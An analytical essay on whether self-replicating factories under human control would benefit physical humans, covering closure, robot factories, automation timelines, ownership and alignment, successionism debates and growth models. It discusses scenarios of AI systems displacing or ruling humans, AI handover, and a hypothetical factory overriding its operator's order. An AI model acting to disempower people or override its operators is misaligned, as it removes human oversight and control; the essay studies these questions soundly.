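# Whether controlled self-replicating technology would benefit human beings

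## Self-replicating technology and human control of it

A self-replicating technology is a set of machines that can together produce all the parts of another such set, with little or no human labour. No such technology exists yet. If factories could build factories that built still more, their number would compound without depending on how many people were available to work in them, and output could grow very fast. Whether people would gain from this depends on whether the machines produced food, housing and medicine or mostly more machines, and on whether the output belonged to everybody or to a handful of firms. The people at issue are physical humans, meaning living people with biological bodies, rather than artificial minds or uploaded minds (human minds copied onto computers).

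### Closure

A machine shop that can make everything it contains except its computer chips comes close to copying itself, but it lacks full closure. Closure is the share of its parts, energy and know-how that a self-replicating system supplies itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a book-length survey of the field, gives a simple test. A factory passes if it could have made every one of its own component parts. Otherwise, somebody has to bring in the missing parts from outside.

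They divide closure into three requirements. Matter closure means that the system can work its materials in every way that building a copy requires. Energy closure means that it can generate enough power in the right forms. Information closure means that it can control every process involved. For matter and energy, they cite the factories of the United States, considered as one system. These factories can produce more factories, since earlier ones produced those that exist now. For information closure, they cite computer viruses, which copy themselves with nobody in charge. This second example seems much weaker, because a virus only copies a file inside a computer that people built and supply with power, which is far simpler than running a steel mill. American factories have always had people working in them, so the examples establish closure of materials and energy but don't show that a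 system can copy itself without human labour.

Closure also explains why the replicating unit would be a network of factories rather than a single robot that copies itself. In 1980 a NASA study team working on a design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon asked whether the factory could make each part at all, make enough of it, and make it fast enough. The team found that adding a machine to fill one gap in what the factory could produce opened new gaps, because that machine had parts of its own, which called for further machines. For example, a robot that assembles robots needs motors, the motors need copper wire and magnets, and making the wire and magnets requires smelters and mines.

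Microchips are the hardest parts for a self-replicating robot to make for itself. Freitas and Merkle estimate that chip-making equipment weighs about 35,000 times as much as the few ounces of chips inside it. At one chip a minute, the equipment would take about 24 days to make its own weight in chips, and it would still have made none of its pumps, lenses or steel frames. No robot could carry such a plant inside it, but one plant can serve a very large number of robots, so it makes sense for them to share it.

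The nearest historical approach to a self-replicating factory was probably Henry Ford's River Rouge complex outside Detroit, begun in 1918 on a site of 1,100 acres. Ford's own mines, forests and plantations supplied iron ore, coal, timber and rubber. The complex made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines, and produced finished cars. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly 100 per cent closure in making and assembling car parts. But it needed a great many workers, and it did not build copies of itself.

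A system can also make most of what it needs to copy itself. Several studies of manufacturing in space concluded that a plant could supply 90 to 96 per cent of its own materials. Engineers call the remainder "vitamin parts", after vitamin C, which people must eat because their bodies cannot make it. A lunar factory that supplied 96 per cent of its own materials would need only a twenty-fifth as much from Earth as one that supplied none, and chips would be the most important items to send.

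### The idea from von Neumann to Freitas and Merkle

The mathematician John von Neumann gave the first detailed account of a self-replicating machine in lectures in 1948 and 1949. He imagined it in a "sea" of spare parts, with a tape that describes the machine. A constructor reads the tape and builds what it describes. A separate copier then duplicates the tape and passes the duplicate to the new machine. The copier is needed because no tape could hold a full description of both the machine and a tape as long as itself. The machine therefore uses the tape twice, first as instructions and then as an object to copy. Biologists discovered a few years later that living cells use their DNA in much the same way.

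Freitas and Merkle list three abilities that von Neumann thought a self-replicating machine must have: carrying out any computation, handling the same sorts of material, energy and information that it consists of, and building any finite machine from a given set of part types. He soon replaced this model of physical parts with a more abstract one on a grid of cells, which he could analyse exactly. His proof therefore shows that a self-copying machine is logically possible, but it leaves out where the parts come from, which is most of the engineering.

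Later writers proposed replicators made of physical parts. In 1956 Edward Moore proposed "artificial living plants", seashore machines that would draw on air, water, soil and sunlight and that people would harvest for their components. In a 1970 lecture, the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined solar-powered factories spreading across a desert, and an "industrial development kit" that poor countries could buy once and then expand to whatever size they wanted. NASA's lunar study followed in 1980. K. Eric Drexler applied the idea at the molecular scale in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), and coined the term "clanking replicator" for large, conventional replicators.

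Scale matters because it changes how much machinery a replicator needs to carry. In their survey of the full range of replicator designs, Freitas and Merkle analyze a manipulator arm of Drexler's with about four million atoms. Placing a million atoms a second, it would handle its own mass in about four seconds, compared with 24 days for the chip plant. However, the arm exists only on paper, so the comparison is more a reason to want molecular machinery than to expect it soon.

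### Copiers, makers and evolvers

A machine that only copied itself would be of little use. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, sort self-replicating systems by what they do besides replicate. "Standard-replicators" build copies of themselves, "maker-replicators" also produce goods and materials while replicating, and "evo-replicators" can also evolve by natural selection.

Human benefit depends on the makers, such as Dyson's kit and Moore's seashore plant, which people harvest. A maker's owner has to choose how to divide its capacity between producing goods and producing more makers. Evolution could override that choice. If copies vary and pass on their variations, those that devote more capacity to copying will tend to become more common, whatever their designers intended. The categories can overlap, since a factory that makes water pumps might also vary from copy to copy.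 A replicator under firm human control would presumably be a maker with safeguards against such variation.

### How close present technology is

Gershenson and Čejková wrote in 2021 that factories in which robots construct other robots had never existed outside fiction. That is now out of date, though less so than recent headlines suggest. On September 12, 2026, the Chinese company UBTECH started production at a plant in Liuzhou. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) reports that the plant can make 10,000 industrial humanoid robots a year and finish one every ten minutes. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), UBTECH's own robots unstack goods, load pallets and carry materials there alongside human staff. Kanchwala (2026), in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, says that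 they "assist" with manufacturing, testing and storage in the current phase. This work is useful, but no job on Gasgoo's list produces a motor, a sensor or a chip.

Tesla is at an earlier stage. By October 2026 it had begun making its first commercial Optimus humanoids, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wanted to reach 20,000 a week in 2027. *Elon Musk quiere fabricar un millón de robots Optimus al año* (Parolari, 2026) lists the hands, autonomy and artificial intelligence among the remaining difficulties, and a photograph with the article shows a human technician assembling an Optimus hand. Musk also says that Tesla lacks the data to train the robots. He wants 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practise in an "Optimus Academy", according to *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026). Tesla therefore needs many robots before they become very useful,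 and people will have to help build that first batch.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages in which AI systems first direct human workers, then direct robots in fully autonomous factories, and finally use nanotechnology. Liuzhou, where software schedules a mix of people and machines, seems to be near the beginning of the first stage.

A blunter test is to imagine an industry with all its people gone and estimate how much it would still produce. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra applies this test in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, and her answer for every major sector is nothing. Tractors and combine harvesters have multiplied how much farms can produce, but they would sit idle without farmers. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could barely keep an industry running without people. An industry reaches "parity" when it would lose more from removing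 its AI systems than from removing its people, and "supremacy" when it would produce more without people. A self-replicating technology needs something like adequacy at the same time in every industry that supplies it, from mining to chips.

Economic accounts offer a more gradual measure. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators that the lab updates monthly, includes the network-adjusted private capital share. This is the share of spending on a good that ends up as payment for capital, such as machines and software, rather than labour, counted along the whole supply chain. Suppose a firm sells a machine for $100, pays $30 in wages, keeps $20 for its owners and spends $50 on supplies. If its suppliers divide their $50 equally between workers and owners, capital receives $20 plus $25, or 45 per cent. Real chains have many more links, and the measure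 counts them all. At 100 per cent, no worker anywhere along the chain would receive anything, and the lab treats this as a full self-replication loop.

The lab tracks electronics and whichever sector has the highest share, since a loop could close in one sector long before the rest. On July 1, 2026, the electronics figure was flat or slightly falling, and the highest figure in any sector was flat and below a peak from earlier in the century. Over the same period, the ordinary capital share, the part of total income paid to owners of capital rather than to workers, kept rising. This happened without much sign that machines are becoming able to make machines unaided. But the lab's indicator measures payments, so higher profit margins could raise it with no change in what the machines can do, and a few thousand robots carrying boxes would hardly affect it.

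### When machines could do without people

Estimates of how long the rest will take differ sharply. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed a milestone she calls self-sufficient AI. This is a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain them, that could keep making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. It requires complete closure, including labour. She thought it might come within five years and would more likely than not come within ten.

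Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks this is much too soon. He estimates a chance of under 10 per cent that it happens within twenty years, a median of fifty years, and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Cotra and Lee discuss why their estimates differ in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an exchange in the magazine *Asterisk*.

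One disagreement is over whether humanoid robots are limited mainly by their software or their bodies. Cotra suspects that they are of little use today mainly because their software is poor. If so, better AI could put many existing robots to work at once. Lee doubts that the bodies are good enough. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it, and a human body lasts for decades, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying. Even after a fully capable prototype exists, he would expect it to take another ten to twenty years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. He saw similarly slow growth with delivery robots. Six years after he watched them work well on a university campus, the company had grown a good deal, but the robots were still not everywhere.

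Lee and Cotra also disagree about the last few per cent of each job. Lee expects firms to buy specialised machines that do 95 to 99 per cent of the work and to hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than a humanoid. The remaining tasks are scattered around the world, so a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn such tasks together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from a single broad training process.

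Another obstacle is knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Cotra answers that firms will train AI systems on that knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems could recover much of it by reading and by trial and error. She also considers it possible that very capable AI will bypass humanoid robots and design small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out, but thinks it could take decades to develop.

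Cotra and Lee largely agree about the present. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee does not dispute it. Both would watch the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids, and Lee adds that a rapid rise in that number, even of mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. There is some sign of a rise. Gasgoo reports that UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, up 268 per cent on a year earlier, though only 921 of them were full-size. This growth seems to have begun to support Cotra's view, but the mechanical doubts remain, and Tesla's trouble with robot hands fits Lee's account better.

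Neither date is quite the one that matters for human benefit, because a network that still needed a few thousand people would fail Cotra's test but could multiply its output with very little human labour. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a whole society by directing people through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace those people at a reasonable cost.

### Control, ownership and alignment

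Freitas and Merkle count a manufacturing system as self-replicating whether people direct it or it runs on its own, so a self-replicating system may or may not be under human control. "Human control" can mean at least three things. Operational control is the ability to direct, stop or limit the machines. Ownership is a legal claim on what they produce. Political control is the power to make and enforce the rules on ownership and use.

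A robot factory in a desert might make water pumps and also the parts of further factories. Its engineers can halt any production line within seconds, but they are paid a salary and own none of the pumps. The pumps belong to the shareholders, most of whom are savers in a foreign pension fund and cannot halt production themselves. The country's parliament holds no shares and employs none of the engineers, but it can tax away half the pumps or forbid the building of a second factory.

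Each group can also lose its form of control while the others keep theirs. A software fault may lock the engineers out while the savers' shares stay valid. A court may cancel the shares while the engineers keep running the lines. If the government collapses, the factory may keep making pumps for the same owners, with no one left to enforce rules about the pumps. Under partial closure, a foreign firm that supplies the factory's chips also has a little operational control without owning anything, because it can limit the factory's expansion by not shipping them.

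Another question is what the machines do when nobody intervenes. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two kinds of alignment for AI systems. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever the effects on others. It has social alignment when its goals also take into account the welfare of everybody it affects.

In one of their examples, Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves out race data to avoid bias, but the program infers race from names and addresses and makes biased decisions anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment because Ted did not get what he wanted. In another, Mark builds a program to keep people engaged on a social network and leaves it running even though it also increases political polarisation. This program does what Mark wanted but harms other people.

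The desert factory could go wrong in Mark's way. Its manager asks for as many pumps as possible, and the factory delivers them while draining the groundwater that nearby villages drink. Conversely, the factory could refuse the manager's order to empty an acid tank into the river, giving weight to the villagers against its own operator. Alignment and operational control can also exist without each other. The factory might do exactly what its manager wants even though its stop switch is broken, or it might keep drifting towards the wrong product while the engineers catch it every time.

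Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and they note that these could be different parties, as they are in the desert. They argue that the two kinds of alignment need different remedies. Alignment with the operator mostly means working out what the operator wants, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to carry it out. Alignment with society usually fails because people's interests conflict, and resolving those conflicts takes laws, norms or markets rather than better engineering. Even with flawless software, a factory would keep draining the villagers' wells as long as its manager wanted pumps and nobody could make him stop.

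Suppose that engineers can stop the machines, courts uphold the shares, parliament can enforce its laws, and the factory does what its manager intends. This control still leaves open who receives the factory's output, both the pumps and the new factories.

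## What counts as good for physical humans

People who call an outcome good for human beings usually mean some mixture of survival, material consumption, health, a habitable environment, and a say over the future. Even if the villagers received every pump from the desert factory, they would not necessarily be better off. They might have plenty of water but foul air, or a comfortable life that a distant owner could end with one order.

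### Five standards and two totals

Survival can mean that the physical humans alive now go on living, or that the species does. The difference matters because everyone could live a long and happy life and have no children. Kellis and Torres (2025), in *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?*, discuss three views of extinction. On the equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths that bring it about, so a peaceful extinction might not be bad. On the further-loss view, the loss of everything that would have come later makes it worse. Pro-extinctionists think that a world without people would be better.

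Consumption is what people eat, live in and use. Suppose an economy makes 100 units of goods a year and people consume 80 of them. Self-replicating factories then raise output to 10,000 units a year, but 9,940 go into more factories, mines and power plants, leaving 60 for people to consume. Output has grown a hundredfold, but the average person consumes a quarter less. Average consumption can also mislead, since one household might consume most of the 60 units.

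Health depends partly on consumption, but a person who consumes a lot can still breathe air that shortens her life. Physical humans also need oxygen, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures. Machines can do without most of these, so a network of factories that used its output only to grow would hardly need a habitable planet. Having a say over the future means being able to refuse an arrangement, bargain over it or change its rules, which for a whole population is close to political control.

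Total output includes every machine that helps to make another machine, so it could stay high with nobody alive. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a scenario in which industries gradually automate until they can sustain an economy without humans, who then die out. He puts 44 per cent on this happening between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. Lee's timeline for machines that can do without people is much longer, which is inconsistent with Critch's estimate. Critch wants to preserve industries that care for humans, such as healthcare, partly because they have a commercial interest in keeping people alive.

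The other total is the value in the universe, which on many views is the well-being of all minds added together, whatever they run on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) leans toward this view when he defines an existential disaster as one that either destroys "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically limits its potential. Artificial minds that began on Earth would presumably count as such life, so every physical human could disappear without an existential disaster, provided that those minds did well.

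### Four cases

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom distinguishes two ways for competitors to overtake a group. The group may lose its resources and die out, or it may survive in undiminished numbers while its share of the population and wealth keeps shrinking. People on Earth would be in the second position if a machine economy spread through the solar system but left Earth as a reserve with clean air, good hospitals and full shops. They would do well on survival, consumption, health and environment even if their share fell to a millionth. This assumes that the reserve could hold out against its competitors, which Bostrom doubts.

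Physical humans have a more limited say, because they might govern Earth but have no influence beyond it. The economist Robin Hanson discusses this possibility in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) and observes that many critics would find it unacceptable for humans to lose their place at the centre of civilisation, even if they lived comfortably and the AIs had earned that place under today's rules.

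Suppose instead that machines undercut wages until people cannot pay for food and housing. Running a mind on a computer costs less than feeding a body, so people upload themselves until no physical humans remain. Total output rises, and total value might rise too. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2014), Bostrom warns against assuming that uploaded workers would hate constant work just because people today would. But his 2004 paper warned that uploads could copy themselves, that their numbers might double within days, and that without limits on copying their average income would fall close to subsistence.

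It is also unclear whether a person who uploads survives. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that enthusiasts rely on two incompatible views. The usual reason for wanting to upload makes sense only if a person is more than a set of physical and psychological patterns, since otherwise survival wouldn't matter, but the usual reason for thinking uploading is possible requires that a person be nothing more than that. Either way, the result is bad for physical humans, since none are left and those who had to upload or starve had hardly any say. Opposition to AI successors doesn't settle this case. Torres (2026) points out in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people who reject such successors still want "posthumans" to take over from the biological species, as long as these are transformed versions of themselves.

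Suppose one firm owns all the machines and gives everyone good food, housing, medicine and parks. Everyone's physical needs are met, but the firm could stop providing these things at any time. An AI ruler would create the same dependence. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a developer at a large AI company who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule over people. He doesn't prefer this outcome, but he thinks it is much better than everybody dying. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports such a handover, and says that the general public strongly opposes it.

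EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all publicly support humans keeping authority over society's future. They disagree about whether people could give up that authority or become unable to use it. The authority matters partly because it protects everything else that is good for people. For example, a modest income that nobody can cancel may be worth more to them than a large one that the technology's owner can cancel at will.

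Bostrom's 2004 paper also describes an advanced civilisation in which nobody is conscious. It begins with uploaded human minds that hire specialised software for arithmetic, then language, and then decisions about their own lives. Those who keep doing such things themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans, and more efficient competitors displace them. Eventually there may be no place for a complete human-like mind. The resulting economy has enormous output and structures far more intricate than any today, but Bostrom calls it "an uninhabited society", and its total value is about zero because its wealth benefits nobody.

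Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. For him, the catastrophe is that the machines that have replaced biological humans aren't conscious, not the replacement itself. For people with bodies, though, machines' lack of consciousness could be convenient. A factory that feels nothing has no claim of its own to the electricity, and if living people receive what it makes, nobody need regret that the factory can't enjoy it.

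### Whether resisting replacement means resisting change

Conscious, thriving successors are harder to judge. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks even AIs with goals unlike ours will probably be conscious and share human social and moral concepts. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he is content to give them some control of the future, just as he would give some to children who did not share his exact values.

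Hanson takes the comparison with children much further. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he observes that human culture is very malleable and has changed over the last 100,000 years at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If it does, even fully human descendants will soon have values that people today find alien, and they may live alongside people today and be more powerful. He argued in a 2012 comment that faster change brings more conflict between generations, however artificial the younger one is. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson discusses a common argument for fearing AI, that nobody can predict what a trained mind will eventually want. He adds that this would also be a reason to fear any descendants whom selection had changed. He thinks anyone who resists replacement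 on these grounds should resist nearly all change.

Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases Hanson's debates about this with several critics. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, replies that customs change while deeper values, such as enjoying one's experiences, stay much the same. She sees nothing good in a process that increases a number but feels nothing. Hanson answers that if customers care about this, manufacturers could cheaply add an "experience" module, and he guesses that buyers would pay at least 5 per cent more for a cook or chauffeur that had one. Grace suspects that some would prefer the version without it. This seems to weaken Hanson's answer, since a buyer who wants dinner has little reason to pay for the cook to have experiences.

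Another critic, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, thinks that an average ancient Greek would get over the shock of the modern world and see a lot of good in it. Hanson lists what the visitor might mind, including the neglect of his gods, disrespect for elders and more promiscuity. Mowshowitz is still mostly comfortable with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, and attributes this to something biological humans share. A commenter on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* replies differently. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce a good engine, but an engineer can still improve one on purpose. People who value joy could likewise choose to make successors who feel it.

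Hanson is probably right that people exaggerate how much they would have in common with their distant descendants. But his argument is about values, and most of what physical humans need has little to do with values. A great-grandchild with a strange religion and shocking views on marriage would still need oxygen, food and a tolerable climate, and so would have a reason to keep them available, while a machine successor might not. Someone can therefore welcome a great deal of cultural change and still consistently object to an economy that makes the planet uninhabitable.

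Hanson's argument is stronger against the demand for a say over the future. An unlimited say would let people alive now dictate to everyone who comes later, and Hanson asks why descendants should not choose what they become. A more defensible version gives each generation a say over its own life and the machines that affect it. Hanson's forecast leaves even this in doubt. He hopes older minds might retire and live off their investments, but says this is far from assured if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years does now.

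### Acceptable successors and plain partiality

The essayist Scott Alexander accepts that some successors would be worth having. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he looks for consciousness, for distinct individuals rather than a hive mind, and for art, philosophy and curiosity. He would regret a galaxy of unconscious machines that did science only to make better paperclips. He doesn't expect people to avoid the choice by merging with AI. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs alone, but now a human partner adds nothing.

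Alexander still has a reservation about successors who meet all his conditions. If a fleet of conscious, cultured aliens were coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources, he would want humanity to fight back, and he thinks this would be no more bigoted than Native Americans not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. In his view, people have rights to life, liberty and property whatever the invader's merits. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace people by force.

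An advantage of this defence is that it does not need to give humans special weight, because the aliens would have the same rights. But it helps less if the successors break no laws. They might outbid people for land and energy, or people might have fewer children each year. In Alexander's optimistic story, humans either stay on Earth or die out, so an outcome he could regard as "basically fine" might contain no physical humans.

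*It's OK to be biased towards humans* gives a more direct defence of preferring humans. It rejects the idea that people matter because of some trait, such as intelligence, in which a machine might surpass them. It argues that knowledge is good because it improves people's lives or gives them pleasure, so a book of wonderful theorems in an empty universe would be worthless. The essay grants that preferring humans is a bias but considers it acceptable, unlike racism, which diminishes the dignity of other humans.

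That answer to the comparison with racism depends on humanity being the right boundary, which the other side disputes. One commenter would instead draw the boundary at the capacity for suffering and well-being, and would object to someone smashing an elephant merely because it wasn't human. The essayist cares about some animals and would care about peaceful, artistic aliens, but cannot define the quality they share, and sees this as a reason not to create new minds of doubtful moral worth. This caution seems easier to defend than the bias toward humans.

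*Eigenism* (2026) argues against the opposite position. It claims that utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total well-being, would replace a billion joyful humans with a vast population of barely happy AIs. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that some people welcome being replaced by AI because it eases the tension of working on a technology they believe is dangerous. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't address their arguments.

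### Minds that gain more from the same resources

The most developed of those arguments is probably in Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they describe nine ways in which digital minds could become one. Some of these ways depend on digital minds needing fewer resources than people. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also think thousands of times faster than people, but this would take more hardware, so speed may add less well-being per unit of energy than it first seems.

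Other ways that digital minds might surpass humans in well-being depend on what well-being is. If it is pleasure, humans may be limited by evolution. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, whereas no single meal can improve that chance nearly as much, so the worst pains may be more intense than the best pleasures. Engineers could design minds without that imbalance. If well-being is getting what one wants, they could create a mind whose only desire, that at least fourteen stars exist, is already satisfied. If it includes knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds might surpass people there too. A sceptic can deny that computers will be conscious, or that a wish about stars matters, but would need to rule out all of these possibilities.

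Shulman and Bostrom say that a simple utilitarian would have to give such minds everything and let humanity perish once humans were no longer useful. More ordinary principles also cause problems. If digital minds multiplied quickly and had an equal right to a basic income, the payment would fall below what a human body needs. If each had a vote, they would soon control taxes and property law. Governments could favour humans, much as they now favour citizens over poorer foreigners, but Shulman and Bostrom ask whether this would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Favouring members of one's own community might not protect humans either, since AI advisers and AI factory workers could belong to it.

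On the view that morality requires us to make existing people happy but not to create more happy people, nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries, and there is a duty not to create them if they would harm people already alive. Once such minds exist, this view no longer gives a reason to ignore their interests. Physical humans therefore have a much stronger case for limiting the creation of digital minds than for neglecting them afterwards.

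Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that gives 99.99 per cent of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. By utilitarian standards, this achieves 99.99 per cent of the best possible outcome. They suggest that ordinary humans might find it at least 90 per cent as desirable as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. The compromise could meet bodily needs fairly well if growth is large enough. Output would have to rise 10,000-fold before 0.01 per cent of it equalled all of today's. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so 0.01 per cent of the solar system's energy could easily include all the sunlight that reaches the planet. The human share would have to include Earth, though, because humans need a breathable atmosphere and computing power elsewhere can't replace it.

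The split does less to protect people's say over the future. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that it is harder to stop one side from trampling the other later. They suggest limiting copying and creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. They point out that humans would surely accept birth limits if garden waste and a reactor could produce a baby every few minutes. They are less sure that it is right to engineer minds to consent, since many people would object to doing the same to children. They defend human privileges by citing other minorities that society protects at some expense, including white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The rhinos' survival depends entirely on what another species decides, so they are not an encouraging precedent.

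### Where the choice of standard changes the verdict

A self-replicating technology is good for physical humans if the people now alive, and any children they choose to have, live at least as long and as healthily as they would have without it, consume at least as much, and keep a planet they can live on. This has to hold for the poorest as well as on average, and it has to last. People also need enough say to protect these conditions and to change the arrangement if it goes badly, but that does not include a right to set the values of their distant descendants.

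The choice between these standards matters most when machines make people rich but powerless. Someone who cares only about consumption and health would call that a success, while someone who insists that people have a say in their future would call it a failure, or at best a benefit that those in power could take away. Conversely, a country that banned self-replicating factories might keep control of its future but lose patients whom the factories' medicines would have saved. People who count total value could approve of either outcome, or of one with no physical humans, depending on how many other minds there were and how well they lived.

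## How a self-replicating economy could grow, with or without human consumers

How much self-replicating technology could do for people depends partly on how fast it can multiply, and it multiplies more slowly when people consume some of its output. A tractor that works on a farm can't also dig ore for the next factory. The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest an economy can grow when it reinvests everything it makes. Von Neumann published the idea in 1937, about a decade before his lectures on self-copying machines.

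### An economy of steel and machines

A hypothetical economy makes only steel and machines, has free ore and energy, and needs no workers. A machine in a steel mill makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a workshop builds one new machine a year from 10 tonnes of steel. Each year, a tenth of all machines wear out.

With 100 machines, the stock grows fastest when 50 are in the mills and 50 in the workshops. The mills make 500 tonnes of steel, exactly enough for the workshops to build 50 machines. Ten old machines wear out, so the stock grows by 40, a rate of 0.4 a year. If 80 machines are in the mills and 20 in the workshops, 600 tonnes of steel go unused and the stock grows by only 10. It also grows by 10 with 20 in the mills and 80 in the workshops, because most of the workshop machines stand idle for lack of steel.

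The same answer comes from a little algebra. Let s be the tonnes of steel made each year, m the number of machines built and g the growth rate. All the steel goes into machines, so s = 10m. The economy needs s/10 machines in its mills and m in its workshops. Each year it must replace a tenth of these and add a further fraction g:

m = (g + 0.1)(s/10 + m)

Substituting 10m for s gives m = (g + 0.1) × 2m, so g = 0.4. If new machines start work at once, growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is 0.69 divided by g, or about 1.7 years.

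A real economy has hundreds of products and needs an equation for each. Governments publish input-output tables, which record how much of every product each industry buys from the others. With these and figures on equipment, the whole system fits on one line:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry, A records what each industry uses up, D what it needs to replace worn-out equipment, and B how much equipment it needs for each dollar of yearly output. A theorem about matrices guarantees that there is only one rate at which all the industries can grow together, and that this rate is the maximum. The equation leaves out households, and adding a term for what they consume lowers the growth rate g.

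### What American industry could do

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of articles from 2026, applies this method to 398 sectors of the American economy. It assumes that machines can do all human work but that technology otherwise stays the same. The result depends heavily on how many hours the factories run. In the "emergency" case, every plant works day and night as in wartime, with pauses for maintenance and cooling equipment. In the theoretical limit, plants run all 168 hours of the week. The table shows yearly growth rates, and each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

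| | Present hours | Emergency hours | All 168 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction takes time | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

If people consumed nothing, the economy would double in about 14 months at emergency hours and in 9 months if every plant ran every hour. A robot economy's doubling time would probably fall between the two.

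Robots and computing make little difference to these figures. The series assumes a robot body that costs $30,000. If it worked around the clock at $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Computing is harder to price, because plausible estimates of how much is needed to match a human brain differ by up to a factor of 10,000. But if robots and computing both cost ten times as much as the series assumes, the emergency rate before mining costs and delays would fall only from 0.79 to 0.46. In the fastest-growing economy, robots account for 1.4 per cent of output and data centres for 0.5 per cent. Machinery accounts for 17.1 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent of American output, and construction for 19.5 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent.

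Growth on this scale also forces miners to use poorer deposits. Copper ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today. An economy ten times the present size would have to mine ore containing about 0.15 per cent. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock, and extracting them may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. However, aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Over the first few doublings, poorer ores reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02.

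Fuel is a bigger problem. Building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the world's oil. Coal is plentiful, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate. The estimates of 0.59 and 0.95 probably understate the difficulty of switching to cleaner energy. They allow for the switch by doubling the capital that mining and drilling require, which lowers the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.70. Yet *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a rate of 0.45 for an economy that runs on solar panels and batteries, and 0.50 for one that runs on nuclear power, both before construction delays. An economy that protected the climate would therefore take about a year and a half to double, or somewhat longer with construction delays.

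Those waits matter because the rest of the economy keeps growing in the meantime. If the economy doubles every ten months, it doubles more than twice while steel sits in a half-built factory for two years. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and the series assumes average waits of six months for structures and one month for equipment.

Other rich countries give similar results. A coarser calculation for 18 of them, assuming free labour, gives rates between 0.39 for Germany and 0.68 for France, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data are unreliable.

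### Getting there from today's economy

These rates apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth, which no country has. America has too many shops and offices, and its machinery industry's share of output is only about a sixteenth of what it would need to be.

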